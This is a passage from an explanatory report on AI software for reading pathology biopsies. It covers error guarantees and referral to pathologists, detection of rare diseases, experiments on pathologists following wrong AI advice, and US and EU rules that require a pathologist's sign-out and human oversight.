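Olsson and colleagues applied the method to biopsies from a screening trial in Stockholm. They trained the software on 6,951 biopsies, calibrated it on 837, and set the confidence level at 99.9%, meaning a tolerated error rate of 0.1%.

| Test biopsies | Wrong without conformal prediction | Wrong with it | Referred to a pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 794 ordinary, same laboratory and scanners | 14 (1.8%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) |
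| 179 with rare tissue patterns | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) |

The software's only error in the ordinary set was classing a cancer as benign. It gave a definite answer on 78% of these biopsies, but about half of those answers were "cancer", and a pathologist would still have to grade and measure those tumours. Only 316 of the 794 biopsies (40%) had a definite answer of "benign" and could have gone unread.

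The saving would be much smaller for whole cases than for individual biopsies. The software referred 28% of benign biopsies, so if referrals were independent, only about 2% of men with 12 benign biopsies would have none referred. The true figure is probably higher, but the study counted individual biopsies and did not report it.

In the rare set, the method caught most of the errors by referring most of the biopsies. The software still gave a definite answer for 36 biopsies, and three of those answers, or about 8%, were wrong. In two cases, it classed samples of Cowper's glands, small normal glands near the prostate, as cancer. The third error involved a cancer that resembled shrunken benign tissue. The software did not correctly clear any benign mimics, so it would have saved almost no work for these patients.

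The calibration set also contained too few cancers to support the 99.9% confidence level. Olsson and colleagues calibrated benign tissue and cancer separately, so that good results on one could not hide errors on the other. The formula above therefore requires at least 999 cancers to support an error rate of 0.1%, but the set had only 366. With that number, the strictest cut-off that still excludes anything would wrongly exclude "cancer" for about one cancer in 367, or 0.27%. The software missed one cancer in 354, which is compatible with an error rate of either 0.1% or 0.27%.

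Grading was much more uncertain. At 80% confidence, the software gave a single correct grade for only 37% of cancers, several possible grades for 43%, no grade for 2% and a wrong answer for 18%. This partly reflects disagreement among pathologists. On 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded, the software's lists included 83% of the specialists' individual grades. A list of two grades may accurately describe a borderline tumour, but a pathologist would still have to choose one for the report.

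### New hospitals and rare diseases

The guarantee holds only if new cases and calibration cases resemble random draws from the same pool. To test what happens when they don't, Olsson and colleagues scanned the same 449 slides on two scanners, then trained the software on images from one and tested it on images from the other. Although only the scanner had changed, the error rate exceeded the tolerated rate. It also exceeded that rate on slides from two other hospital laboratories, at Stavanger University Hospital in Norway and Karolinska University Hospital.

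A statistical comparison of the new outputs with the calibration set could reveal these differences. Olsson and colleagues estimated that it needed 49 biopsies to detect the change of scanner, and 10 and 12 to detect the changes at the two hospitals. A laboratory could run this comparison before relying on the software, or use it to monitor for later drift. If the comparison finds a difference, recalibrating on labelled local cases can restore the guarantee for that laboratory's usual mix of patients.

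Recalibration does little for a rare disease. If the disease occurred in one of every 5,000 biopsies, collecting even the 19 examples needed for an error rate of 5% would take about 95,000 biopsies. Without a separate calibration for that disease, the software could misclassify every case of it and still stay within its overall error rate.

### Anomaly detection

In anomaly detection, developers train a network on the kinds of tissue a laboratory handles every day, and the software then scores new samples by how much they differ from it. They therefore don't have to collect examples of every rare disease.

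Dippel and colleagues tested such software on stomach and colon biopsies from the Charité hospital in Berlin. The ten most common findings account for about 90% of such biopsies. The remaining 10% in their material contained 56 different diseases, many of them cancers. The tests used 1,973 slides with common findings and 200 with rare ones (100 from each organ).

The best method, outlier exposure, trains a network to tell patches of common stomach or colon tissue from patches of other organs, such as the kidney, liver and prostate, which stand in for the missing diseases. A patch's anomaly score is the probability that it belongs to the second group, and a slide's score is the average of its highest-scoring tenth of patches. The images in the second group have to be fairly similar to the common tissue, or the task is too easy for the network to learn anything useful. When the researchers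 used everyday photographs instead of other organs, the software separated rare from common colon slides barely better than chance.

The software scored a randomly chosen slide with a rare finding higher than one with a common finding 95.0% of the time for the stomach and 91.0% for the colon. Cancers were the easiest group to detect. The software gave high scores to carcinomas, lymphomas, sarcomas and melanomas that had spread from the skin, although its common-tissue training slides included none of them. This is an advantage over an ordinary classifier, which depends on examples of each disease.

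Subtle changes were harder for the software to detect. It did not recognise intestinal spirochaetosis, in which bacteria form a thin fuzzy line along the bowel's surface, or pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discoloration. It also had difficulty with collagenous and lymphocytic colitis, which IGUANA often missed too. Averaging the top tenth of patches may also dilute a small abnormality. If the abnormality fills 1% of the tissue, nine-tenths of the patches in the average come from elsewhere on the slide.

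*Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies* (Xi, 2026), a summary dated 30 September 2026, also reports high accuracy for unfamiliar cancers and some missed subtle changes. It appears to describe the 2024 study rather than a new test.

Diseases that develop gradually from common tissue present another difficulty. Dippel and colleagues had to leave low-grade colon adenomas out of the training slides because some patches closely resembled high-grade ones. *Nineteen Foundation Models and Barrett's Esophagus* (Maier, 2026) describes a similar pattern in ordinary classification. Researchers in Munich tested 19 general-purpose pathology models on 3,528 slides from patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The models found cancer but had difficulty with dysplasia, the stage before it, which expert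 pathologists often disagree about too.

### How much work anomaly detection could remove

Dippel and colleagues calculated how many slides the software could pass as containing no rare finding at different levels of sensitivity.

| Share of rare findings flagged | Stomach slides passed | Colon slides passed | Colon, without spirochaetosis and pseudomelanosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.2% | 4.2% | 22.3% |
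| 99% | 51.9% | 5.0% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 72.9% | 38.2% | 85.2% |

The last column leaves out pseudomelanosis and spirochaetosis, which together made up only six of the 100 rare colon slides. Dippel and colleagues justify this by noting that pseudomelanosis is harmless and that pathologists usually need special stains to see spirochaetosis. But spirochaetosis is an infection, and a laboratory could not remove those slides from the queue in advance.

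The evidence is too limited to support one study's conclusion that the software could already diagnose up to a third of biopsies with common findings without any risk of missing a rarer disease. The researchers set the thresholds on the same slides they used to measure the reduction in workload, and finding all of 100 slides with rarer diseases is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%.

The software transferred fairly well to slides from LMU Munich, which used a different scanner. Without retraining, it ranked a rare slide above a common one 94.5% of the time for the stomach and 85.9% for the colon. This test was somewhat easier than one at a new hospital would be, because the researchers excluded slides with pronounced tears typical of the Munich laboratory and matched the severity of colon inflammation to that in the Berlin slides.

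A slide without a rare finding can still be abnormal. The common findings included bacterial gastritis, which may need antibiotics, and polyps that affect when a patient needs another colonoscopy. Among slides with common findings, only 230 of 961 from the stomach and 507 of 1,012 from the colon showed normal tissue. Another program would have to diagnose the rest. Dippel and colleagues propose combining the two programs but did not test this.

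In LMU's *AI in medicine*, Klauschen, one of the study's supervisors, says AI could automatically diagnose around a quarter to a third of cases. According to the same statement, pathologists still need to confirm the diseases AI identifies. If so, only normal slides could go unread. If normal slides pass the strictest threshold as often as slides with other common findings, about 9% of the stomach slides with common findings could go unread.

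### Learning to defer

The methods described so far refer a case when the software's output is doubtful, without considering whether a pathologist would do better. Learning to defer also considers how well the pathologist is likely to do. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier, which proposes the diagnosis, together with a "rejector", which decides whether the classifier or the human expert should answer. To train the rejector, developers need the expert's answers on many cases, including the wrong answers.

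When several pathologists are available, the system can also choose which one reviews a case. Suppose that on one type of polyp the software is right 70% of the time, pathologist A 65% and pathologist B 90%. An image of such a polyp should go to B, but a system that referred every doubtful image to whoever was free might send it to A, who is less accurate than the software.

Without a limit, such a system tends to send B most of the work. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), of the universities of Surrey and Monash, address this in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*. They cite a radiologist who made a wrong diagnosis on a day when he read 162 cases, compared with an average of 50. Their training method repeatedly estimates who should interpret each image, adjusts those estimates to keep everyone's average share within set limits, and updates the system to match. It also estimates labels that a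 pathologist did not give, so each pathologist has to label only some of the training images.

One test used images of colon tissue that three pathologists had labelled. Against the reference labels, the pathologists were 91%, 87% and 99% accurate, and the software alone was 82% accurate.

| | Two pathologists, no limit | Two pathologists, equal shares | Three pathologists, no limit | Three pathologists, equal shares |
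|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by software | 54% | 55% | 25% | 24% |
| Sent to pathologist 1 | 31% | 25% | 17% | 26% |
| Sent to pathologist 2 | 15% | 20% | 12% | 23% |
| Sent to pathologist 3 | – | – | 46% | 26% |
| Accuracy of the combination | 90.1% | 89.7% | 97.4% | 96.4% |

Sharing the work equally lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. With three pathologists and equal shares, random assignment would have been about 90% accurate, so choosing who answers which image added about six points. But the combination was less accurate than the third pathologist alone. With two pathologists, the software decided over half of the images, and the combination was about one point less accurate than the better pathologist.

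The percentages weigh all mistakes equally, so calling a cancer normal counts no more than confusing two kinds of polyp.

*Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up using the same images, also lets the software combine its answer with a pathologist's. The researchers found that software trained without a target for its share of the images can send almost all of them to pathologists, because the pathologists are usually more accurate. Their method therefore adds a penalty whenever the software decides less than a chosen share of the images.

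Zhang and colleagues also criticise a common way of reporting results. Researchers often train one system, rank all the test images by how strongly it favours referral, and calculate accuracy at every possible referral rate. A laboratory cannot do this, because it has to decide on each case before seeing the ones that follow. The same method gave quite different results when Zhang and colleagues trained it for different referral rates, so researchers who report only the best curve can make a system look better than it is.

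The pathologists can change too. In another test by Nguyen and colleagues, on images of mouse bone, the people who did best on the training images did not always do best on the test images, and a system without workload limits relied too heavily on those people. A hospital with trainees and temporary staff would also regularly have new pathologists whose strengths the system had not learned. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) covers referral to a population of experts. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes choosing among experts with conformal prediction, which avoids training a separate referral system.

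### From image patches to patients

The colon results are for small image patches, whereas a pathologist reports on a patient. A slide contains many patches, and a pathologist has to open it if the software refers even one of them. If each slide had 20 patches and each patch had an independent 5% chance of referral, 64% of slides would have at least one referral. That figure would be lower if the referred patches clustered on the same slides, but software that decides half of the patches could still leave pathologists with nearly all of the slides.

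The pathologists in these tests also had less information than they would in a laboratory. A patch leaves out the surrounding tissue, the patient's other biopsies and the clinical history, any of which can settle a doubtful diagnosis. Pathologists might therefore be more accurate on whole cases, and referring cases to them might be more beneficial.

The pathologists had labelled the images beforehand, with easy and difficult ones mixed together. In practice, a referral system would send them mainly difficult ones, so the tests cannot show whether they would stay as accurate through a day without easy cases.

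## Experiments on pathologists who receive wrong advice

In the hospitals described above that have adopted AI for biopsies, a pathologist still reviews every case and can overrule the software. Pathologists catch fewer of its mistakes if they stop judging for themselves once they have seen its answer.

Suppose, with invented figures, that software fails to flag 3% of cancers, so that 300 in every 10,000 would be missed without a pathologist, and that a pathologist working alone also misses 3%. If their errors were independent, the pathologist would miss about 9 of those 300. If the software's output led the pathologist to accept 30% of its misses, and the pathologist missed 3% of the rest, about 96 would go undetected. The review would still catch about two-thirds of the software's misses, but far fewer than the 97% it would catch if the errors were independent.

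Advice can affect a pathologist in several ways. Automation bias means accepting the software's wrong answer over one's own correct one. Anchoring means moving an estimate towards the software's answer, often without fully adopting it. A pathologist may also search less carefully where the software has marked nothing. They may then never see a cancer the software missed, so urging them to question its conclusions would not help much.

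### Estimating the share of tumour cells

Before a laboratory tests a tumour for mutations, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If there are too few, the test may miss a mutation. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage in 20 images unaided, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI program's estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each session, they had a ten-second countdown.

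The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also counted how often pathologists changed a correct estimate to an incorrect one after seeing the software's advice. They treated an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one sequencing method needs at least that share of tumour cells.

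In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (about 7%), a participant who had been right alone followed the software to the wrong side of the 25% cut-off. In another 29, the software's correct estimate led a participant to correct an error. At this cut-off, switching to the software's side did slightly more harm than good, even though the average error fell.

The 7% understates how often participants gave in to wrong advice, because it is a share of all estimates made with AI, including those where the advice was right. If, for example, the software had been on the wrong side of 25% for five of the 20 images, participants would have received wrong advice 140 times, and the 38 switches would be 27% of those. The rate would be even higher among participants who were right at first.

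But some of the 38 switches would probably have happened without AI. People rarely give the same percentage twice, and a change from 24% to 26% counted as a switch. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how common such changes were.

The countdown did not make the switches more frequent; there were 19 in each condition. The average error in those cases was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4, but with so few cases and such widely varying errors, this difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that participants relied more on the software when hurried is stronger, because that comparison used nearly all of the estimates and was statistically significant.

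The experiment also measured anchoring. On average, participants' final estimates were about halfway between their unaided estimates and the software's. Someone who first said 20% and then saw 40% would typically settle near 30%. If the true figure were 20%, that participant would wrongly pass the sample as suitable for sequencing, despite moving only halfway toward the software's estimate.

Anchoring is not always a mistake, since moving halfway towards the software's estimate is sensible if it is as good as one's own. Participants also discounted bad advice to some extent. In the researchers' statistical model, the software's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the participant's own and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference probably overstates how well participants could tell good advice from bad, because someone whose first estimate was far off would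 be likely to do better on a second attempt even without advice, and so end up closer to good advice.

The task resembles grading or measuring a tumour more than deciding whether cancer is present. Counting every cell takes too long for routine work, so the participants had no quick way to check the software's percentage. A pathologist making a diagnosis can check the software's advice by re-examining the suspicious glands, looking at the patient's other samples or ordering IHC. The software was highly accurate on only about half of the images. A commercial product would probably be wrong less often, which would lower the 7%, but its users might trust it more.

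*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper apparently on the same experiment, found that participants followed the software more closely when its estimate was similar to their own wrong one. This is partly to be expected, since a person's second estimate tends to be near their first. But participants also became more confident when the software's estimate agreed with theirs.

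### Missed cancers and wrong diagnoses

In experiments on diagnosis, too, wrong advice led pathologists to abandon correct answers. In Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, eight French pathologists diagnosed 115 biopsies from the throat, mainly the larynx, in two sessions, one with AI and one without, held in random order. IHC cannot settle these diagnoses, so pathologists must rely on how the tissue looks.

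The set included 39 invasive cancers, which gave 312 cancer readings in each session. The pathologists missed the cancer in about 54 readings without AI and 35 with it. In 19 of those 35, the software had also missed the cancer, and in five of those 19 the same pathologist had recognised it without AI. The software therefore appears to have prevented many more misses than it caused.

The other 14 shared misses show that the pathologist and the software can make the same mistake independently. The software missed six of the 39 cancers, on slides with crushed tissue, awkwardly angled cuts or an unusual appearance. Pathologists working alone missed the cancer in at least 29% of their readings of those six slides, compared with 17% of all cancer readings. Even a pathologist who had never seen the software's output would therefore be less likely to catch its misses than their average accuracy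 suggests.

The pathologists also rejected good advice. In 15 readings, the software correctly classified the tissue as invasive cancer, but the pathologist called it high-grade dysplasia. A campaign to make users more sceptical could increase this kind of error.

Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, asked 11 pathologists to distinguish two types of liver cancer on 80 slides. Their accuracy was 89.8% unaided and 91.4% with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect depended on whether the software was right. When it was, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 4.3 times as high as without it, but when it was wrong, about one time in six, they fell to a quarter of the unaided odds.

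For a pathologist with a 90% chance of being right without advice, those odds mean about a 97% chance with correct advice and 69% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowered accuracy at every level of experience. In the polyp experiment described earlier, pathologists were also less accurate with AI on the slides the software misclassified, though that result could be due to chance.

Pathologists still corrected many of the software's errors. The liver program alone was 84% accurate, well below the accuracy of the pathologists who used it. In *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*, a panel of 14 readers using AI agreed with expert grades more closely than the panel without AI or the software alone. Review by a pathologist therefore adds protection, even though it is not an independent check.

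The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a much larger effect in radiology. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures show how strongly advice can influence doctors, but they do not predict error rates in pathology.

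Testing the software alone cannot reveal these effects. Saraf and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their prostate study, in which no readers used the AI, and call automation bias in pathology an "important but incompletely characterised risk".

### Searching unmarked tissue

In *Are fast labeling methods reliable?* (2020), Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues asked ten experts, mostly from veterinary institutes, to find dividing cells (mitoses) in images of skin tumours from dogs. The experts first marked the cells unaided. At least two weeks later, they corrected a set of marks that they believed a computer had produced. The researchers had removed the marks from 20% of the true mitoses and added the same number of false ones.

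| | Unaided | Correcting the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Found true mitoses with marks removed: easy | 66% | 41% |
| Found true mitoses with marks removed: medium | 43% | 26% |
| Found true mitoses with marks removed: hard | 26% | 18% |
| Accepted false mitoses: least convincing | 14% | 71% |
| Accepted false mitoses: medium | 17% | 77% |
| Accepted false mitoses: most convincing | 26% | 84% |

The experts found fewer of the unmarked mitoses when other cells were marked, even if the unmarked ones were easy to recognise. Average time per image fell from 338 to 111 seconds, so they probably searched less. But they may also have noticed some of the unmarked mitoses and taken the lack of a mark as evidence that they weren't mitoses. Eye tracking could have distinguished between the two explanations.

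The marks still improved the results overall, because most of them were right. Their effect on the detection of cells the software had left unmarked varied with the task. When the experts classified easily distinguished cells from horses' lungs, they found 78% of these unmarked cells if they could see the software's marks and 84% if they couldn't. On a harder task with cells containing iron, they found 10% with the marks and 28% without.

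The experts were preparing training data rather than diagnosing a patient, so they may have taken less care than they would with a report. Software that missed a fifth of mitoses would also be poor by current standards. Still, the results give reason to doubt that pathologists using AI search unmarked tissue as thoroughly as they would without it. In the Porto experiment, two pathologists recognised a tiny cancer unaided but no longer called it cancer when they used the software.

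### Remedies and the time they take

In *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions*, Meyer, Khademi and colleagues (2022) asked 116 pathologists and students to grade 12 prostate biopsies. Accuracy was 87% without AI and 92% with it, and participants also decided faster with AI. Telling them how accurate the software was and how it reached its decisions made no significant difference. The participants may not represent practising pathologists because, according to CAP Today, the researchers recruited them through an open Facebook group and did not check their credentials.

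Displaying the software's uncertainty could in principle help pathologists catch its errors, but the less experienced pathologists in the throat study followed its wrong answers despite low confidence scores. The screen showed each score and labelled it high or low, and all six cancers that the software missed had low scores. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert, which they did not test.

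A laboratory could instead hide the software's low-confidence answers, so that the pathologist reads those slides unaided. This might reduce accuracy very little, because the pathologists agreed with the reference diagnosis about equally well with and without AI when the software's confidence was low. But the laboratory would lose whatever time the software saved on those slides, which are likely to be among the slowest to read.

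Requiring a locked first opinion makes the pathologist search the whole slide before seeing any marks, but it doesn't stop them from abandoning a correct answer afterwards. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted each image before they saw the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct feedback and fell by 4.8 points after wrong feedback (9.6 among students). The first opinion may also not be fully independent. In Articulate Pro, a pathologist put off ordering a stain because the AI check would follow.

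Locking a first opinion also eliminates the reading time that a concurrent read would save. As a compromise, pathologists could lock a first opinion on only some slides. If AI saves 22% of reading time, as in Porto, and pathologists read one slide in five unaided first, the saving drops to less than 18%, before counting the time spent on disagreements. This would protect only the chosen slides, unless pathologists didn't know in advance which slides were chosen and stayed more careful throughout.

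In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024), Gu, Yang and colleagues had 32 pathologists, residents and students use AI to look for 88 mitoses in images of brain tumours. They then took the majority answer from randomly chosen groups of three. The groups were about 31% better than single readers using AI at keeping a correct answer when the software was wrong. They would have missed roughly 14 mitoses instead of 16 and marked about 8 false ones instead of 15.

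If each of three readers saves 22% of their time, the three together still spend 2.3 times as long as one unaided reader. Majority voting therefore takes too long for routine slides, but it could suit a few difficult ones for which a laboratory would want a second opinion anyway.

Gu and colleagues also discuss interfaces that make users wait for an answer or think before accepting it. These have reduced over-reliance in other fields but may lead doctors to reject correct advice. Explanations take effort to read, and busy doctors may ignore them. Participants in the tumour-cell experiment still followed wrong advice even though the screen showed which cells the software had counted and used example images to explain its estimate.

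Training is the most popular recommendation but has the least evidence behind it here. Radiology societies in North America run courses on how AI can bias judgement, and some pathology societies are starting to do the same. The pathologists in the throat study had a video tutorial and a written guide, but the less experienced ones still relied on low-confidence answers. Training pathologists on slides where the software had failed might work better.

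### Loss of skill

Experience offers some protection against wrong advice, though the liver study shows that it does not remove the problem. In the tumour-cell experiment, participants relied less on the software if they had more years of practice or were more confident in their unaided estimates. When specialists in the throat study missed a cancer with AI, they tended to call it high-grade dysplasia, a less harmful mistake than the low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue that less experienced colleagues reported.

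If pathologists use AI from the start of their training, they may not build that protection. Trainees learn partly by committing to an answer and finding out it was wrong. A concurrent read gives them less of this practice because they see the software's answer before committing to their own. A second read could improve their training, because they would get feedback on every slide within minutes instead of waiting for a supervisor.

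This loss of skill is inferred from how people learn, not measured. The experiments above compared people at different career stages over a few sessions. Measuring a loss would require following the same pathologists for years and regularly testing them without AI. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues propose tracking pathologists from the start of their training into the first years of independent practice, but their aim is to find out whether training helps them use AI effectively.

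Specialists could lose skills too, especially in tasks they hand over almost entirely to the software, such as counting mitoses or measuring tumours. They would need those skills whenever the software failed or a new version behaved differently. Their diagnoses also serve as the reference standard for testing software, so if their judgement gradually moved towards the software's, the software would appear more accurate without having improved.

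The survey at the end of Articulate Pro shows why such a change would be hard to recognise. Three-quarters of respondents said they were confident in the software's Gleason score, although it had agreed only moderately with pathologists' grades during the second-read phase. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* interprets this as a learning curve. The pathologists may have learned when to trust the score or just become used to it.

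### Harder slides and fatigue

Rule-out would change the mix of slides that pathologists read as well as reduce their number. In the large-bowel example used earlier, where the software ruled out about 20% of slides, the abnormal share would rise from 65.5% of all slides to about 81% of those pathologists still read. The remaining normal slides would be the ones hardest for the software to distinguish from disease.

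The average slide would therefore take longer to read. If a normal slide takes two minutes and an abnormal one four, the average rises from 3.3 to 3.6 minutes. A pathologist who still read 100 slides a day would work about half an hour longer. To keep the same hours, the pathologist would have to read only about 92 slides a day, or fewer if the remaining normal slides were slow to read.

Easy slides may also give pathologists a rest. A pathologist who reads only doubtful cases all day could tire sooner and make more mistakes towards the end, even if total reading time stayed the same. In cytology, accuracy fell when staff read more than 100 slides a day with computer assistance, but that study examined the number of slides rather than their difficulty, so it is only indirect evidence for biopsies.

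The change could also help pathologists stay alert. In a screening programme where 10% of slides were abnormal, the same software would raise that share to about 20% among the slides left for pathologists. Harder work can also be more interesting, whereas staff in the British cervical screening trial found assisted reading more monotonous than manual reading.

Interviews can show how pathologists feel about such changes. Drogt, Milota and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating artificial intelligence in pathology*, interviewed users about their experiences and expectations of AI. Fatigue also needs measuring, because pathologists may not notice their accuracy falling. A laboratory could mix slides with known diagnoses into the ordinary queue and compare error rates early and late in the day, before and after introducing rule-out. The extra slides would take up some of the time that rule-out saves.

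## What laws and device authorisations require of the pathologist

As of early October 2026, no regulator in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to have approved software that issues biopsy reports without a pathologist's sign-out. The barrier is clearest in the US, where federal law requires the person who examined the tissue to sign the report. The EU has no equivalent rule covering all its members.

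Device law governs what a manufacturer may sell and for what purpose, while laboratory and professional rules govern who may issue a diagnosis. A country could therefore allow a program to be sold for automated reporting even if no laboratory there could legally use it that way.

### What American labels allow

The FDA authorises a device for the intended use stated on its label. *Paige Prostate*, a copy of the agency's 2021 decision from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, sets out the steps for one such device. The pathologist examines the whole slide and decides on a diagnosis before activating the software. If the software finds something suspicious, it marks one point on the image, and the pathologist looks again and makes the final decision. According to the label, the output "should not be used as the primary diagnosis". Pathologists must also carry out their usual complete evaluation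 of the slide.

The authorised use is therefore a second read. The concurrent read that Articulate Pro tested in English hospitals falls outside this American label.

The evidence behind the decision came from the same arrangement. Sixteen pathologists read 527 slides, and their average sensitivity rose by 7.3 percentage points when they used the software. In a separate test, the software alone missed cancer on about 17 of 311 slides, a sensitivity of 94.5%. That miss rate may be acceptable when a pathologist has already read every slide, but it would be a poor basis for leaving slides unread. The FDA lists false negatives among the device's risks and relies on a qualified pathologist's evaluation to reduce them. If no pathologist read the slides, the agency would have to assess the risks again.

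The 2021 decision also created a regulatory category for later products. Every device in it must carry statements that it is an adjunct and that users should fully evaluate the slide themselves. To sell rule-out software, a company would probably need a new category, supported by new evidence.

Ibex's Galen Second Read, which rechecks cases first called benign, entered the existing category in 2025. The FDA says laboratories must not use the software's output "to rule out prostatic AdC or to preclude pathological assessment" (AdC is adenocarcinoma, the most common form of prostate cancer). When the software flags a slide, the pathologist can change the diagnosis, reject the alert or order further tests.

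Two later products estimate a patient's prognosis instead of looking for cancer. According to the FDA, a pathologist must find cancer in the biopsy before a laboratory uses ArteraAI Prostate. ArteraAI Breast, which the agency cleared in May 2026, uses tissue from surgery. HealthDay's *FDA Clears ArteraAI Breast for Breast Cancer Risk Stratification* (2026) reports that it estimates the risk that an early breast cancer will spread.

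Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) lists only seven authorised programs for whole-slide images up to 28 April 2026. Four date from 2004 to 2009 and score IHC stains. The other three are Paige Prostate, Galen Second Read and ArteraAI Prostate.

The FDA accepts automated diagnosis in some cases. It allowed laboratories using AutoPap to leave a quarter of cervical smears unread by a person, and in 2018 it authorised a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a specialist's interpretation. A patient who tests positive for eye disease then sees a specialist, whereas a biopsy often settles the diagnosis.

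### Who may sign an American tissue report

Federal laboratory rules would block an automated report even if the FDA authorised the software. The regulations in the eCFR, the government's online code, require a qualified person, normally a pathologist, to sign every tissue pathology report. If the signature is electronic, "the individual who performed the examination and made the diagnosis" must authorise it. If that person is away, a colleague can sign only after re-examining the tissue.

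A pathologist who signed a batch of software-written reports without opening the slides would not seem to meet this requirement. The rule does not mention AI, and a lawyer might argue that a pathologist who reviews the software's findings has performed an examination. That argument would be much harder to make for a slide nobody had opened. Automated reporting would probably need a change to the regulation.

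The rules for cervical smears are more permissive. They allow automated screening devices if the laboratory follows the manufacturer's instructions, and they require a supervising pathologist to confirm abnormal smears but not every normal one. The same section contains the daily limit on smears, while the tissue section has no daily limit and no provision for automated screening. Laboratories also release many routine blood results automatically when the values fall within a set range, so the signature rule applies only to certain kinds of laboratory work.

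The FDA's label restricts laboratories less than it appears to. *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, 2026), from the Digital Pathology Association, explains that the agency does not normally regulate how a laboratory uses a device. In 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down the FDA's attempt to regulate tests that laboratories develop themselves, which can include tests that use a device in ways its label does not cover. An American laboratory may therefore be able to use prostate software as a concurrent read if it validates that use itself, though it would still need the pathologist's signature.

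American payment rules already allow for results that involve no doctor. According to Silberman and colleagues, Medicare treats AI as part of a physician's service when a pathologist does the work, and as a laboratory test when no physician is needed. The American Medical Association's billing codes also have a category for "autonomous" AI. These categories determine how Medicare and insurers pay for a service, not whether a laboratory may offer it.

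### How the EU would classify COBIx

The EU has separate regulations for general medical devices (2017/745) and for in-vitro diagnostics (2017/746), which examine samples taken from the body. Both sort products into risk classes, but the classes differ.

| | General medical devices | In-vitro diagnostics |
|---|---|---|
| Classes, from lowest risk to highest | I, IIa, IIb, III | A, B, C, D |
| Main basis for classifying diagnostic software | The harm that a wrong decision could cause | The disease and the purpose of the test |
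| Software for diagnosing cancer | IIb or III, depending on the possible harm | C |
| Outside assessment before sale | Required | Required |

The COBIx protocol from University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire NHS Trust describes the program as an in-vitro diagnostic device but places it in class IIb under Rule 11 of the general medical device regulation. That regulation excludes in-vitro diagnostics, whose own classes do not include IIb. The protocol also mentions plans for in-vitro diagnostic certification, so the reference to class IIb may be a drafting error.

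COBIx appears to belong under the in-vitro rules because it examines images of tissue taken from the body. Those rules put devices for screening, diagnosing or staging cancer in class C. COBIx would detect cancer as well as inflammation and other disease, so class C seems right. Class D mainly covers tests for dangerous infections and for matching blood and organs.

Class IIb might be too low even under the general rules. Rule 11 puts software in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration, as a missed bowel cancer could.

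An independent organisation called a notified body would assess COBIx whether it was in class IIb under the general device rules or class C under the in-vitro rules. The in-vitro rules would require evidence that the tissue features the software uses are related to disease, that it measures them reliably, and that its results are accurate in patients. They would also require the manufacturer to publish a summary of the device's safety and performance, which the general rules require only for implants and class III devices.

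The notified body assesses the manufacturer's stated purpose, which can include working without a doctor. The class does not determine whether software may issue a report alone. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained EU certification for ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. EU device law therefore seems to allow automated biopsy reports if the evidence is good enough. Member states still decide who may practise medicine and issue a diagnosis, so a certified product might be usable in one country but not another.

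### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside assessment. Class C diagnostic software meets that condition.

Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The people overseeing it must also be aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

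The Act does not say that a person must check every result from a medical device. By contrast, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It is unclear how much individual review Article 14 requires for biopsies. A hospital could argue that a pathologist who monitors an automated reporting service, and can suspend it, provides enough oversight, but that pathologist could not override a wrong report on a particular patient without noticing the error.

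The 2026 Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need assessment under EU product law, including medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed removing medical devices from the direct scope of these duties and addressing AI through device law instead, so the requirements could still change. The device regulations already apply.

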